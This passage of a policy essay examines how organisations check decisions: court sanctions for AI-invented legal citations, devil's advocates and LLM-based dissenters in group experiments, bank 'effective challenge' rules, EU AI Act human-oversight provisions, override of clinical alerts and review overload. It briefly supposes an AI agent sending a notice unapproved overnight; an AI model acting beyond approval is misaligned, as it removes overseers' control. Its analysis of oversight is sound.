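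Opponents reply that lawyers already have a duty to check their filings. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected an AI certification in 2024 for this reason. In 2026 it used its existing powers to fine a lawyer $2,500 for submitting unverified AI-generated briefing and not being candid about it. A new certification seems unlikely to change the behaviour of someone who ignores the existing ones.

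Rodriguez agrees that the standard needs clarifying but also wants to change how it is enforced. An opponent who seeks sanctions must now first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the paper. Rodriguez would end that protection for invented authorities and let judges impose sanctions on their own initiative without finding bad faith. These changes would raise *d* and *F* in the calculation above, while a new line in the certification would mostly serve as a reminder that *p* is not zero. But lawyers would also have less reason to correct errors quickly.

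The committee responsible for the civil rules was due to discuss an AI-specific certification on 21 October 2026. Baker Botts reported that the committee's agenda materials recommended against one on the grounds that courts already have the tools they need. Overley reported that the judiciary's wider AI rules project was stalling by early November.

The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, went ahead alone with a certification rule. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there certifies that a human has independently verified it. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) compares the rule with a narrower one proposed in Texas.

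| Signature certifies that | Florida | Texas (proposed) | Tenth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quotations are genuine | Under "accurately cited" | Yes | Yes |
| Each authority supports the point it is cited for | Not expressly | No | Yes |

The first draft of the Tenth Circuit's rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI. After public comment, the court extended it to every filing. As a result, judges don't have to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI, and the rule covers lawyers who have forgotten which sentences came from a chatbot. If a lawyer breaks the rule, the court may treat the affected argument as abandoned or dismiss the appeal.

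### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific journals and conferences have weaker penalties. They can reject a paper, retract it after publication, or refuse the author's later work, but they cannot fine her or enter judgment against her, and no single rule binds them all. Rejection does little harm if she can submit to another venue the next week, while a retraction is public and stays with her name. She may also have a dozen co-authors, any of whom could have added the reference, so one signature for the group does not identify who should have checked it.

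Invented references are probably less likely to be caught in a paper than in court, because a paper has no opposing side with a reason to look up every reference. A venue could use software, but when invented references are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a flag alone is too weak a basis for punishing an author. Journals would also need something like a court's order to explain, and someone with time to read the answers. The ICML reviewers who used language models despite a ban showed that a ban without reliable detection is weaker still.

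### What a signature leaves unchecked

Penalties work best against the errors that are easiest to prove. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the judge counted only citations that were plainly made up. He left out real cases whose holdings the lawyer had "completely mischaracterized", although he called such citations grossly misleading and said they might deserve sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). Other judges, including the one in *Barteca*, do punish misstated holdings. But good lawyers often disagree about whether a case supports an argument, and a judge will hesitate to penalise a bad inference that the lawyer may sincerely believe.

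This could lead people to put their effort into the wrong check. A lawyer who fears a fine for invented cases may check only whether each case exists, perhaps with software. The official could do the same with the clinic memo. Every source in it is real, so she could honestly sign Florida's certification and still recommend closing the clinic for a reason nobody had tested.

People also get used to signing documents without checking them. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports on a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides filed AI-invented citations, and two of the four had signed papers electronically without reviewing them. The judge called the case an example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". In *LiveVideo*, the lawyer had let other people file under his login. Certifying a document without checking it is as easy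 as producing one without checking it. The lawyer in *Jimenez-Fogarty* swore that she checks citations by hand against legal databases, but the judge found that this could not be true of the briefs in question.

The penalty also comes late. In *Flycatcher*, about sixteen months passed between the first false brief and the fee award. A court can strike a brief and continue the case, but if the health authority learned a year after the closure that the official had signed a false statement, disciplining her would not reopen the clinic.

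An organisation can make careless signing harder by asking for specifics. The official would sign a table of claims and supporting records, like the one her manager filled in, instead of the statement "I have verified this memo". Auditors could then check a random share of signed memos before the authority acts on them. If they open the records behind one memo in five, an author who lists a file she never read has a real chance of being caught. The audits would also show how often signatures are false, which no court yet knows about its own filings.

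## Does it help to have someone argue against the conclusion?

An audit gives the official a reason to check her memo, but she still has to doubt an explanation she believes. An organisation can give that job to somebody else by creating a *challenge role*, which is a person, team or system whose task is to argue against a conclusion or test it. At least three people could challenge the clinic memo. The board could appoint one of its members as *devil's advocate*, to argue for keeping the clinic open whatever he thinks. A colleague of the official might honestly doubt that patients moved to the hospital. The clinic's remaining doctor has a personal reason to challenge the memo, because she would lose her post if the clinic closed.

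The objectors may all use the same argument, but the board should not react the same way to each. As with the assistant's echoes, the strength of an objection as evidence depends on how much more often the person objects to false claims than to true ones. Suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital explanation is false. The rates here are invented.

| Who reads the memo | Objects if the explanation is false | Objects if it is true | Chance it is false, after an objection | Chance it is false, after no objection |
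|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | 100% | 100% | 50% | (always objects) |
| Colleague with an honest opinion | 60% | 15% | 80% | 32% |
| Doctor who would lose her post | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |

A devil's advocate objects because that is his job, so the board learns nothing from the fact that he objects, whereas it learns a lot if the colleague does. The doctor would fight almost any case for closure, so her protest barely changes the odds. But if she read the explanation closely and didn't object, the board could be fairly confident in it.

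These figures leave out what people say. If the doctor produces a staff rota showing that her colleague left eighteen months ago, it no longer matters why she went looking for it. A devil's advocate who found the rota would be just as useful, but without a fact like that he has only arguments to offer.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared people's reactions to the same argument from a devil's advocate and from someone who meant it. She describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of them agreed with her that the award should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award.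 When he dissented, he was either giving his own opinion or playing a role the experimenter had assigned him, and his arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their original view.

Nemeth and her colleagues then varied what people knew about the devil's advocate: that he privately agreed with the position he was arguing, that he privately disagreed with it, or nothing. This time they counted and rated the solutions people proposed, and sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the advocate, including the one who believed his own case. Being assigned the role seems to weaken the argument. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really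 argue with a person who is pretending.

These experiments measured how people think rather than whether they decide correctly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied a step in between, the search for evidence. Groups tend to look for information that favours the option they already prefer, much as the official asked about bus routes to the hospital and never about staffing. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already preferred the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search. The groups' confidence explained an important part of the effect, so dissent may work largely by making people less sure they have finished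 looking.

Disagreement can also bring out facts that only one member of a group knows. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile*, a task in which the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know. In a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 135 groups of three did such a task, choosing among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when no member had started with the right candidate. A dissenter can therefore help even when wrong. If one board member had blamed a cancelled bus route for the fall in visits, the board might have asked for records that pointed to neither the bus nor the hospital.

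An assigned devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a real dissenter, but probably better than having nobody argue the other side. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary of the research in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

AI assistants could make real dissenters harder to find. If three board members each ask the same assistant why visits fell, all three may arrive with the hospital in mind, and the board will resemble the groups that hardly ever found the right candidate. The chair can't order people to disagree, but she can find out whether they do by having each member write down an explanation from the attendance figures before anyone reads the memo or asks an assistant. She could then start the discussion with whoever wrote something different. If everyone wrote "the hospital", she should appoint a devil's advocate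 and consider whether they all got the idea from the same source.

### Language models as devil's advocates

People who play devil's advocate may fear for their standing in the group, so researchers have tried giving the role to a language model, which has no standing to lose. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used one in groups already receiving advice from another AI system. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added one to groups in which three senior members outranked one junior member. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried one on a hidden profile, a task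 in which members must pool information that only some of them hold to find the best option.

| Study | People and task | Effect on accuracy | Effort and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend | Higher with one of four versions | Longer discussions; lowest ratings of teamwork with the version that worked |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 48 people in 12 groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire | No right answer to score | Higher satisfaction, no significant change in workload |
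| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | 96 people in 24 groups did the same two tasks | No right answer to score | Juniors more satisfied when the model raised its own objections, less when it relayed theirs |
| Córdova and colleagues | 414 people in 138 groups chose the best of three job candidates | 56.5% of groups right with the model, 32.6% without | No difference in workload |

The study by Chiang and colleagues comes closest to the problem of stopping bad advice from a machine. Each person read a defendant's profile and made a prediction, then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp. After a group discussion, everyone could revise their prediction, and the majority view became the group's decision. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and its accuracy on such defendants was 48%, compared with 66% overall.

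The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. It argued against one of two targets, either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view. Each target had two versions of the devil's advocate. One posted three questions at the start and then stopped. The other joined the discussion, checking every message and challenging the writer's reasoning if she was analysing the case and agreed with the target.

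Only the version that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations. This is encouraging but weak evidence, partly because the researchers compared four versions with the same control group. If none of the versions worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual significance test about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

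It is also less relevant to bad advice than it first appears. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The improvement came mainly on the kinds of defendant that RiskComp had seen in training, and the advocate did not reliably help with other kinds. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because the advocate had been given no information about how RiskComp was trained. It could say that a prediction might be biased, but it could not tell which ones were.

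The groups with the successful version of the advocate did best, but their members rated their teammates' information only 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. The meal experiment showed a similar mismatch between what people liked and what helped them.

Córdova and colleagues report a much larger gain. In their task, each candidate had ten ratings. Every group member saw the same four, plus two that nobody else saw. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message, which scored highest when people were agreeing quickly without objections. If the best score was above 70, the model wrote that message and sent it either to the whole group or privately to one member. With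 either method, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without the model.

GPT-5 had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not have identified the best candidate, and the members must have supplied the facts. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without GPT-5.

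The results don't show how much the devil's advocate contributed to this, because most groups also received summaries and many received nudges. A group counted as right only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a last holdout, which is close to the opposite of what a devil's advocate is for. Members also started with information that pointed them to different candidates, so these groups already had the real disagreement that helped in the 2006 study, and a board whose members all suspect the hospital would be a harder test.

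### When a model speaks for a person

A junior analyst at the health authority could easily know about the missing doctor but not want to contradict the official in front of the board. Lee and colleagues recreated this pressure in the 2025 study of seniors and juniors by giving three seniors a say over a junior's pay. The seniors' instructions led them to prefer the safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. GPT-4o joined the chat after about every eight messages and questioned the emerging consensus. Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, but the juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

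The 2026 study reports the same finding, but it probably isn't an independent replication because it appears to include the earlier groups. In both papers, the juniors' psychological safety with the model averages 4.08 with a standard deviation of 2.15, and the outcome scores also match. Counting the papers as two studies in favour of AI counterarguments would therefore count the same twelve juniors twice.

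The later study adds a private channel, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *Amplifying Minority Voices*. A junior could send an objection to the model, which would reword it and post it as its own, so the seniors would have no one to punish. Because the model also raised objections of its own, the seniors could not tell whether anyone in the group disagreed.

Juniors who used the private channel felt less safe than they had in the ordinary chat. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average psychological safety fell from 4.25 to 3.17, and their satisfaction with the process fell from 3.79 to 2.92. Juniors whose groups had the model's own objections, without the private channel, rated their satisfaction 4.92. Only twelve juniors tried each version, but the interviews help explain the result. The juniors saw nobody take up their doubts, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just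 kind of ignored it."

The seniors behaved reasonably, because they knew that the model objected regularly whatever the merits of the case, so its objection was no sign that anything was wrong. The private channel protected the junior's name, but it removed the main reason for listening to her by making an honest opinion, which should have counted for a good deal, look like a routine one. If the health authority's analyst is afraid to speak, she would do better with a channel to someone who knows that a real person is worried and can ask what she has seen.

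### Opponents in court

An opponent in a lawsuit has a motive that a devil's advocate lacks, because she gains if the other side's argument fails. In *Flycatcher*, another defendant's lawyer found the invented cases. *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two cases from 2026 that show how far one can rely on opponents to catch such errors.

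In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer's brief to a federal appeals court cited two cases that do not exist and contained a false quotation. Opposing counsel missed these errors. At oral argument the lawyer denied using AI, and later admitted in a letter to copying the passage from another brief, which is untraceable. The court admonished the lawyer in March 2026 but went no further, partly because the mistake was unintentional. It also criticised opposing counsel, whose failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", but did not create a formal duty to check an adversary's citations.

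In the *Prince Global* bankruptcy, a party filed an emergency motion containing citations that AI had invented. Opposing counsel noticed them and told the party, which then reported its errors to the court and credited opposing counsel with finding them.

The difference is most likely due to what the false citations supported. In *Dec*, they were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeals court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on that standard, so opposing counsel would have gained nothing by disproving it. A lawyer with limited time looks up the cases that hurt her client, so even a very good one can miss a false source for an undisputed point. Two cases can't establish this explanation. They also can't give a detection rate, because invented cases that both sides and the judge overlook go unreported.

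The same could happen with the clinic. Its remaining doctor might accept that patients prefer the new hospital and dispute only the official's estimate of the savings. She knows that her colleague left, but she may not connect this with a claim she isn't disputing. The board should ask her about each claim the recommendation depends on, not just invite her to respond to the proposal.

Relying on an opponent has two other drawbacks. The author may leave the checking to the opponent, as the lawyer in *Flycatcher* tried to do, and the opponent may not be able to afford it. Most office decisions have no opponent unless someone creates one. Patients can't attack a memo they have never seen. If the authority sent the memo and the attendance file to the clinic's staff and a patients' group a month before the vote, it would gain several readers who have a strong motive to find errors and, more importantly,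 know the clinic.

### A permanent unit for disagreement

Intelligence agencies cannot publish their reasoning for outsiders to attack, so some employ their own critics. After the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. This goes further than the American sourcing rules, which require analysts to consider alternatives to their own conclusions. A permanent unit's staff can read the same secret reports as the analysts and spend weeks on a contrary case, which a board member who argues the other side for one afternoon cannot do.

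Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 took Israel by surprise even though the unit existed. The unit's staff may have shared the assumption they were supposed to question, which would be a failure of independence. Or they may have warned of an attack, and their readers may have dismissed the warning as the unit's routine disagreement. These failures would need different remedies. Finding out which one happened would require both the unit's papers from the months before the attack and a record of what readers did with them.

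Even a clear warning in those papers would need careful reading. Suppose such a unit writes 20 contrary papers a year and one turns out to be right. After any disaster, an investigator has a good chance of finding a paper that predicted something like it. But a general who ignored all 20 would have been right 19 times, and he couldn't have known which one to believe. Anyone who judges the unit by its one correct paper ignores the false alarms, as a vendor might with a claim detector.

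A unit could make its warnings easier to use by saying how strongly it believes each one. It might mark most papers as exercises and a few as real disagreement, and state what it would expect to see within a month if the accepted view were wrong. This only works if the unit's staff are free to agree with the analysts. A unit that must always object is in the same position as the devil's advocate in the table above, no matter how good its access is.

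### Getting a fact out of an objection

Arguing against the conclusion becomes a ritual when everybody already knows what the decision will be. The chair asks for the case against, a member gives it, and the board votes as it had intended. The minutes then show that the board considered objections, which may make the decision look better tested than it was. Chiang and colleagues saw something similar within a single session. Participants stopped answering the researchers' model when it repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

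A chair can make this harder by continuing the discussion after someone raises an objection. For each objection, the board could write down a fact that would settle it, the record that contains the fact, and who will look it up.

| Objection | Fact that would settle it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Patients may not have gone to the hospital" | New hospital patients who live near the clinic | The hospital's registrations |
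| "Perhaps they couldn't get an appointment" | Appointments offered each month | The clinic's schedule |
| "The community values its clinic" | None that bears on why visits fell | Consider it separately, as a reason to keep the clinic |

This matters even more if the objections come from an AI system. The official could ask her assistant for the five best arguments against closure and get five fluent paragraphs within seconds. One might be that older patients struggle with online booking, which sounds plausible but has no more evidence behind it than the move to the hospital. A model instructed to object will object to sound reasoning too. The board might then reject a good memo because of an invented problem, or realize the problem is invented and trust a bad memo more. Software that compares claims with sources could check the objections as well as the memo, but it would miss the same kinds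 of errors in both.

It is safer for a model to ask questions than to supply reasons. GPT-5 helped the hiring groups without knowing anything about the candidates, because the people in the chat had the facts. A person working alone may not need a model to raise objections. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students revised their plans for a city's website. Some received objections from an antagonistic AI agent, and others got written instructions for raising such objections themselves. Both groups reported reconsidering their work more, and made more improvements, than students who only looked it over again. The students with the agent also came up with more new ideas and discarded more of them.

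Questions don't help if nobody present can answer them. Even with a devil's advocate and a model in the discussion, the board wouldn't learn about the missing doctor if nobody in the room had seen the clinic's schedule. The hiring groups could find the right candidate only because the researchers had made sure that their members held the necessary facts between them. In a real organisation, the person who knows the decisive fact is often too junior for the meeting or works in another building. At the clinic, that person is probably the receptionist, who has been telling callers for eighteen months that no appointments are available that week.

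The official's manager could send her one sentence from the memo and ask whether it is true, so she would not need to play a role or win a debate. Her answer would be a sincere objection backed by a record, which no participant in the experiments received. The board could still close the clinic after hearing it.

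## Who can stop a decision, and when does the stop hold?

Whether the receptionist's answer keeps the clinic open depends on the authority's procedure. That procedure may allow the manager only to add the answer to the memo as a comment, or it may forbid a vote until somebody has explained the fall in visits.

### Advice, gates and defaults

The rule can block a decision, while the comment is only advice. Much also depends on what happens if nobody acts. The official might circulate her memo on Monday and say it will go to the board on Friday unless someone objects. Or the memo might stay on her manager's desk until he signs it. Suppose 100 such memos each contain a serious error, and the manager has time to read 30 of them properly before Friday and catches the error in half of those.

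| Procedure | Held back on Friday | Sent to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless he objects | 15 | 85 |
| Waits until he approves | 85 | 15 |
| Waits until he approves, but he signs the unread ones to clear his desk | 15 | 85 |

The numbers are invented, but the pressure behind the third row is real. If he reads sound memos at the same rate, waiting for his approval also delays 70 of every 100 sound memos, and colleagues will ask him to sign faster. If he gives in, the board receives as many flawed memos as it would without the approval requirement, but they carry his signature.

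Bank regulators make a similar distinction between a *human in the loop* and a *human on the loop*. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, a person in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. With a person on the loop, work continues by default, so the arrangement helps only if that person notices the problem in time.

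Software can enforce either one. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a control layer under which authorised people must supervise, validate or be able to override every critical decision. That wording permits very different rules. If an AI agent has drafted a notice to the clinic's landlord, a rule requiring validation holds the notice until somebody approves it, whereas a rule requiring only the ability to override would let the agent send it at two in the morning, and the official might not find out until nine.

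### Effective challenge in US banks

A person who objects also needs enough standing for others to act on what she says. US bank supervisors addressed this in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It dealt with quantitative models, such as the formulas that banks use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on three things:

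- *Competence*: the challengers know enough to analyse the model and criticise it.
- *Incentives*: they are separate from the people who built it, and their pay and the bank's culture reward them for finding faults.
- *Influence*: they have explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the support of senior management.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) contains the same text, which the agency adopted in 2017 with technical changes. The guidance warns banks against leaving the challenge to a model's users, who tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay and are less likely to challenge an outcome that benefits them. For the same reason, a manager told to save money would question a memo more closely if it favoured keeping the clinic open than if it favoured closing it.

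At the health authority, nobody has all three of knowledge, motive and power. The clinic's remaining doctor has the knowledge and the motive but no power over the agenda, and the manager has some power but hasn't seen the clinic's schedule.

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still defines effective challenge in terms of expertise, independence, and the "standing and influence to effect any change", but the definition no longer includes advice about pay and culture. Enforcement is also softer, because a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

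A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The clinic memo would also have fallen outside the 2011 definition, which covered only models with quantitative output. However, the older guidance asked banks to apply rigorous controls to more qualitative methods. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI. By October they were asking banks directly whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

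On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. Under its main principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. A basic program that can make payments may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) picks out a passage on reviewers, who may need expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, modify, pause or halt an action. Information and capacity are useful additions to the 2011 list, because a competent, motivated and powerful reviewer with 70 unread memos will still miss things. But this framework sets no enforceable standards either. (The OCC prepared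 it with the help of AI and added a note that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it, much like the certifications that some courts accept from lawyers.)

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These systems include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what the overseers should be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of their automation bias, decide not to use an output or override it, and interrupt the system.

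Some of these powers are easier to test than others. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A regulator can test that by pressing the button. The clause on automation bias, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, calls only for overseers to remain aware of a "possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. An inspector can't see awareness, and awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

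All of these powers let the system continue until somebody uses them. Article 14 requires approval before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exemption could remove the safeguard where people need it most.

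None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body. The official's assistant would probably never be covered, because the Act does not list drafting a memo about a building and its staff as a high-risk use.

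### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. If so, requiring oversight is worse than useless, because it reassures legislators and the public, who may then accept a faulty or controversial system they would otherwise have rejected. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when the system fails.

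Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say. This resembles an admissibility standard, since an agency without evidence couldn't go ahead.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it does more than catch errors. Someone who loses a benefit because of an algorithm needs a named person who can hear her complaint and reverse the decision. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't answer the point about blame. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility without meaningful control. A clerk who answers for 400 decisions a day is in that position even if she can reverse them.

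Another reply is that a person with an AI system can make fewer errors than a person without one, as the cardiologists with AMIE did, so society may benefit even if overseers miss many of the system's errors. Naito objects that the absolute number of failures matters in fields where mistakes do severe harm. If a system halves the error rate but the number of decisions triples, the total number of errors rises by 50%. But the number of decisions may not grow in a hospital with a fixed number of patients.

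The evidence on human review supports Green's first claim only in part, because reviewers do stop some errors, and they stop more when the task requires them to give reasons. His second claim, that oversight rules lead people to accept bad systems, is plausible but harder to test, since nobody can observe what a legislature would have decided without the rule. His criticism applies most strongly to the clause on awareness and less to the two-person gate, which at least prevents anyone from acting before the check. An agency that planted known errors and published how many its overseers caught would meet much of his demand.

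### Warnings that people can dismiss

Hospitals have decades of experience with advice that the user can dismiss. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts.

A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared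 with only 12% of the kidney ones. It looks as though doctors got into the habit of dismissing irrelevant alerts and then dismissed important ones too, although the study couldn't establish what they were thinking.

A stronger stop changes behaviour more. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert to prevent a drug interaction*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that was very difficult to get past. The alert warned against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians gave up the risky order after 57.2% of the hard alerts, compared with 13.5% of cases under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed.

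### Pauses that nobody can skip

A mandatory pause stops everyone, whether or not anything looks wrong. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has the whole team stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Two large studies compared surgical results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist.

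| Study | Setting | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) | Eight hospitals in eight countries | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Both changes in the second row could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so other improvements at those eight hospitals may account for some of its result. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, which left less room for improvement. But the province had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and a team can complete a checklist for the report without having the conversation it is supposed to prompt.

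Alerts and pauses therefore fail differently. People dismiss an alert, but they wait out a pause without checking anything. If the authority made every closure wait a week, the clinic memo would sit unchecked for that week. The pause is useful only if restarting the work requires something that nobody can produce without checking, such as the clinic's appointment schedule.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

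A stopping condition is easier to apply if people write it before they have anything to lose. In the second exchange, the official could easily have said which gaps in the evidence would be serious. By the tenth, she has a finished memo and a meeting on Friday, and almost any gap will look tolerable to her.

Researchers who review scientific literature already register a protocol that sets out their methods in advance, so that they can't choose methods that suit their results. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a set of guidelines for reviews done with AI, adds an appendix to this protocol. The appendix states the AI's task, the model and version, how the team will validate the output, which decisions a person must approve, how the AI might fail, and a stopping rule. The team has to date and justify any later change to the appendix.

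The guidelines are strictest about searching. Before using AI, the team lists a few "must-find" studies that any adequate search should return, so nobody has to judge whether a search looks thorough. If a search written by a model misses known studies in a pilot, Moghaddam and Alipour count it as a failure, and the team has to repair it before it can influence the review.

The longer the list, the stricter this gate is. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an evaluation in which searches written by a language model found a median of 85% of the relevant studies. If a search has an 85% chance of finding each study on the list, independently of the others, its chance of finding all *n* and passing is 0.85*ⁿ*, which is 44% for five studies, 20% for ten and 4% for twenty. Repeated repairs also weaken the gate, because the team is then fitting the search to the list. It would be safer to keep a few of the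 studies aside for a final test.

A team also needs to set the thresholds in advance. In one policy review that Moghaddam and Alipour describe, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles. The estimated rate of wrongful exclusion was zero, but the upper confidence bound was 5%. A team that first saw that bound after the model had saved it months of reading would have a strong motive to accept it.

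ARISMA has not been tested as a whole. Moghaddam and Alipour refined it through video calls with 21 researchers and information specialists chosen for their expertise. The calls may have made the guidelines clearer and more practical, but they can't show whether teams that follow the guidelines make fewer mistakes.

### Limiting the queue without reading it

If too much work arrives, any of these gates can become the case described in the third row of the first table. Naito proposes limiting how much work reaches reviewers, without anyone judging whether it is true. An AI filter that judged content could hallucinate, and a human filter would use up the time it was meant to save.

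Naito's starting point is that proper review is possible only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of documents, *L* the time that one needs, and *C* the reviewers' available time. Evidence from patent offices suggests what happens otherwise. When examiners' promotions left them fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

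If capacity is fixed and the load grows by a share *g* each year, the load exceeds capacity after ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*) years, where *s* is capacity divided by the present load. Suppose the official's manager has ten hours a month for reviewing and needs eight, so *s* is 1.25. If AI-assisted drafting makes the load grow by 30% a year, he will run out of time in about ten months. Doubling his hours would postpone that by 2.6 years. Naito stresses that extra capacity only delays the overload, and recommends slowing the growth instead. But for someone this close to the limit, halving the growth rate to 15% would delay it by only nine months. He would do better with more hours now and a cap that stops the growth.

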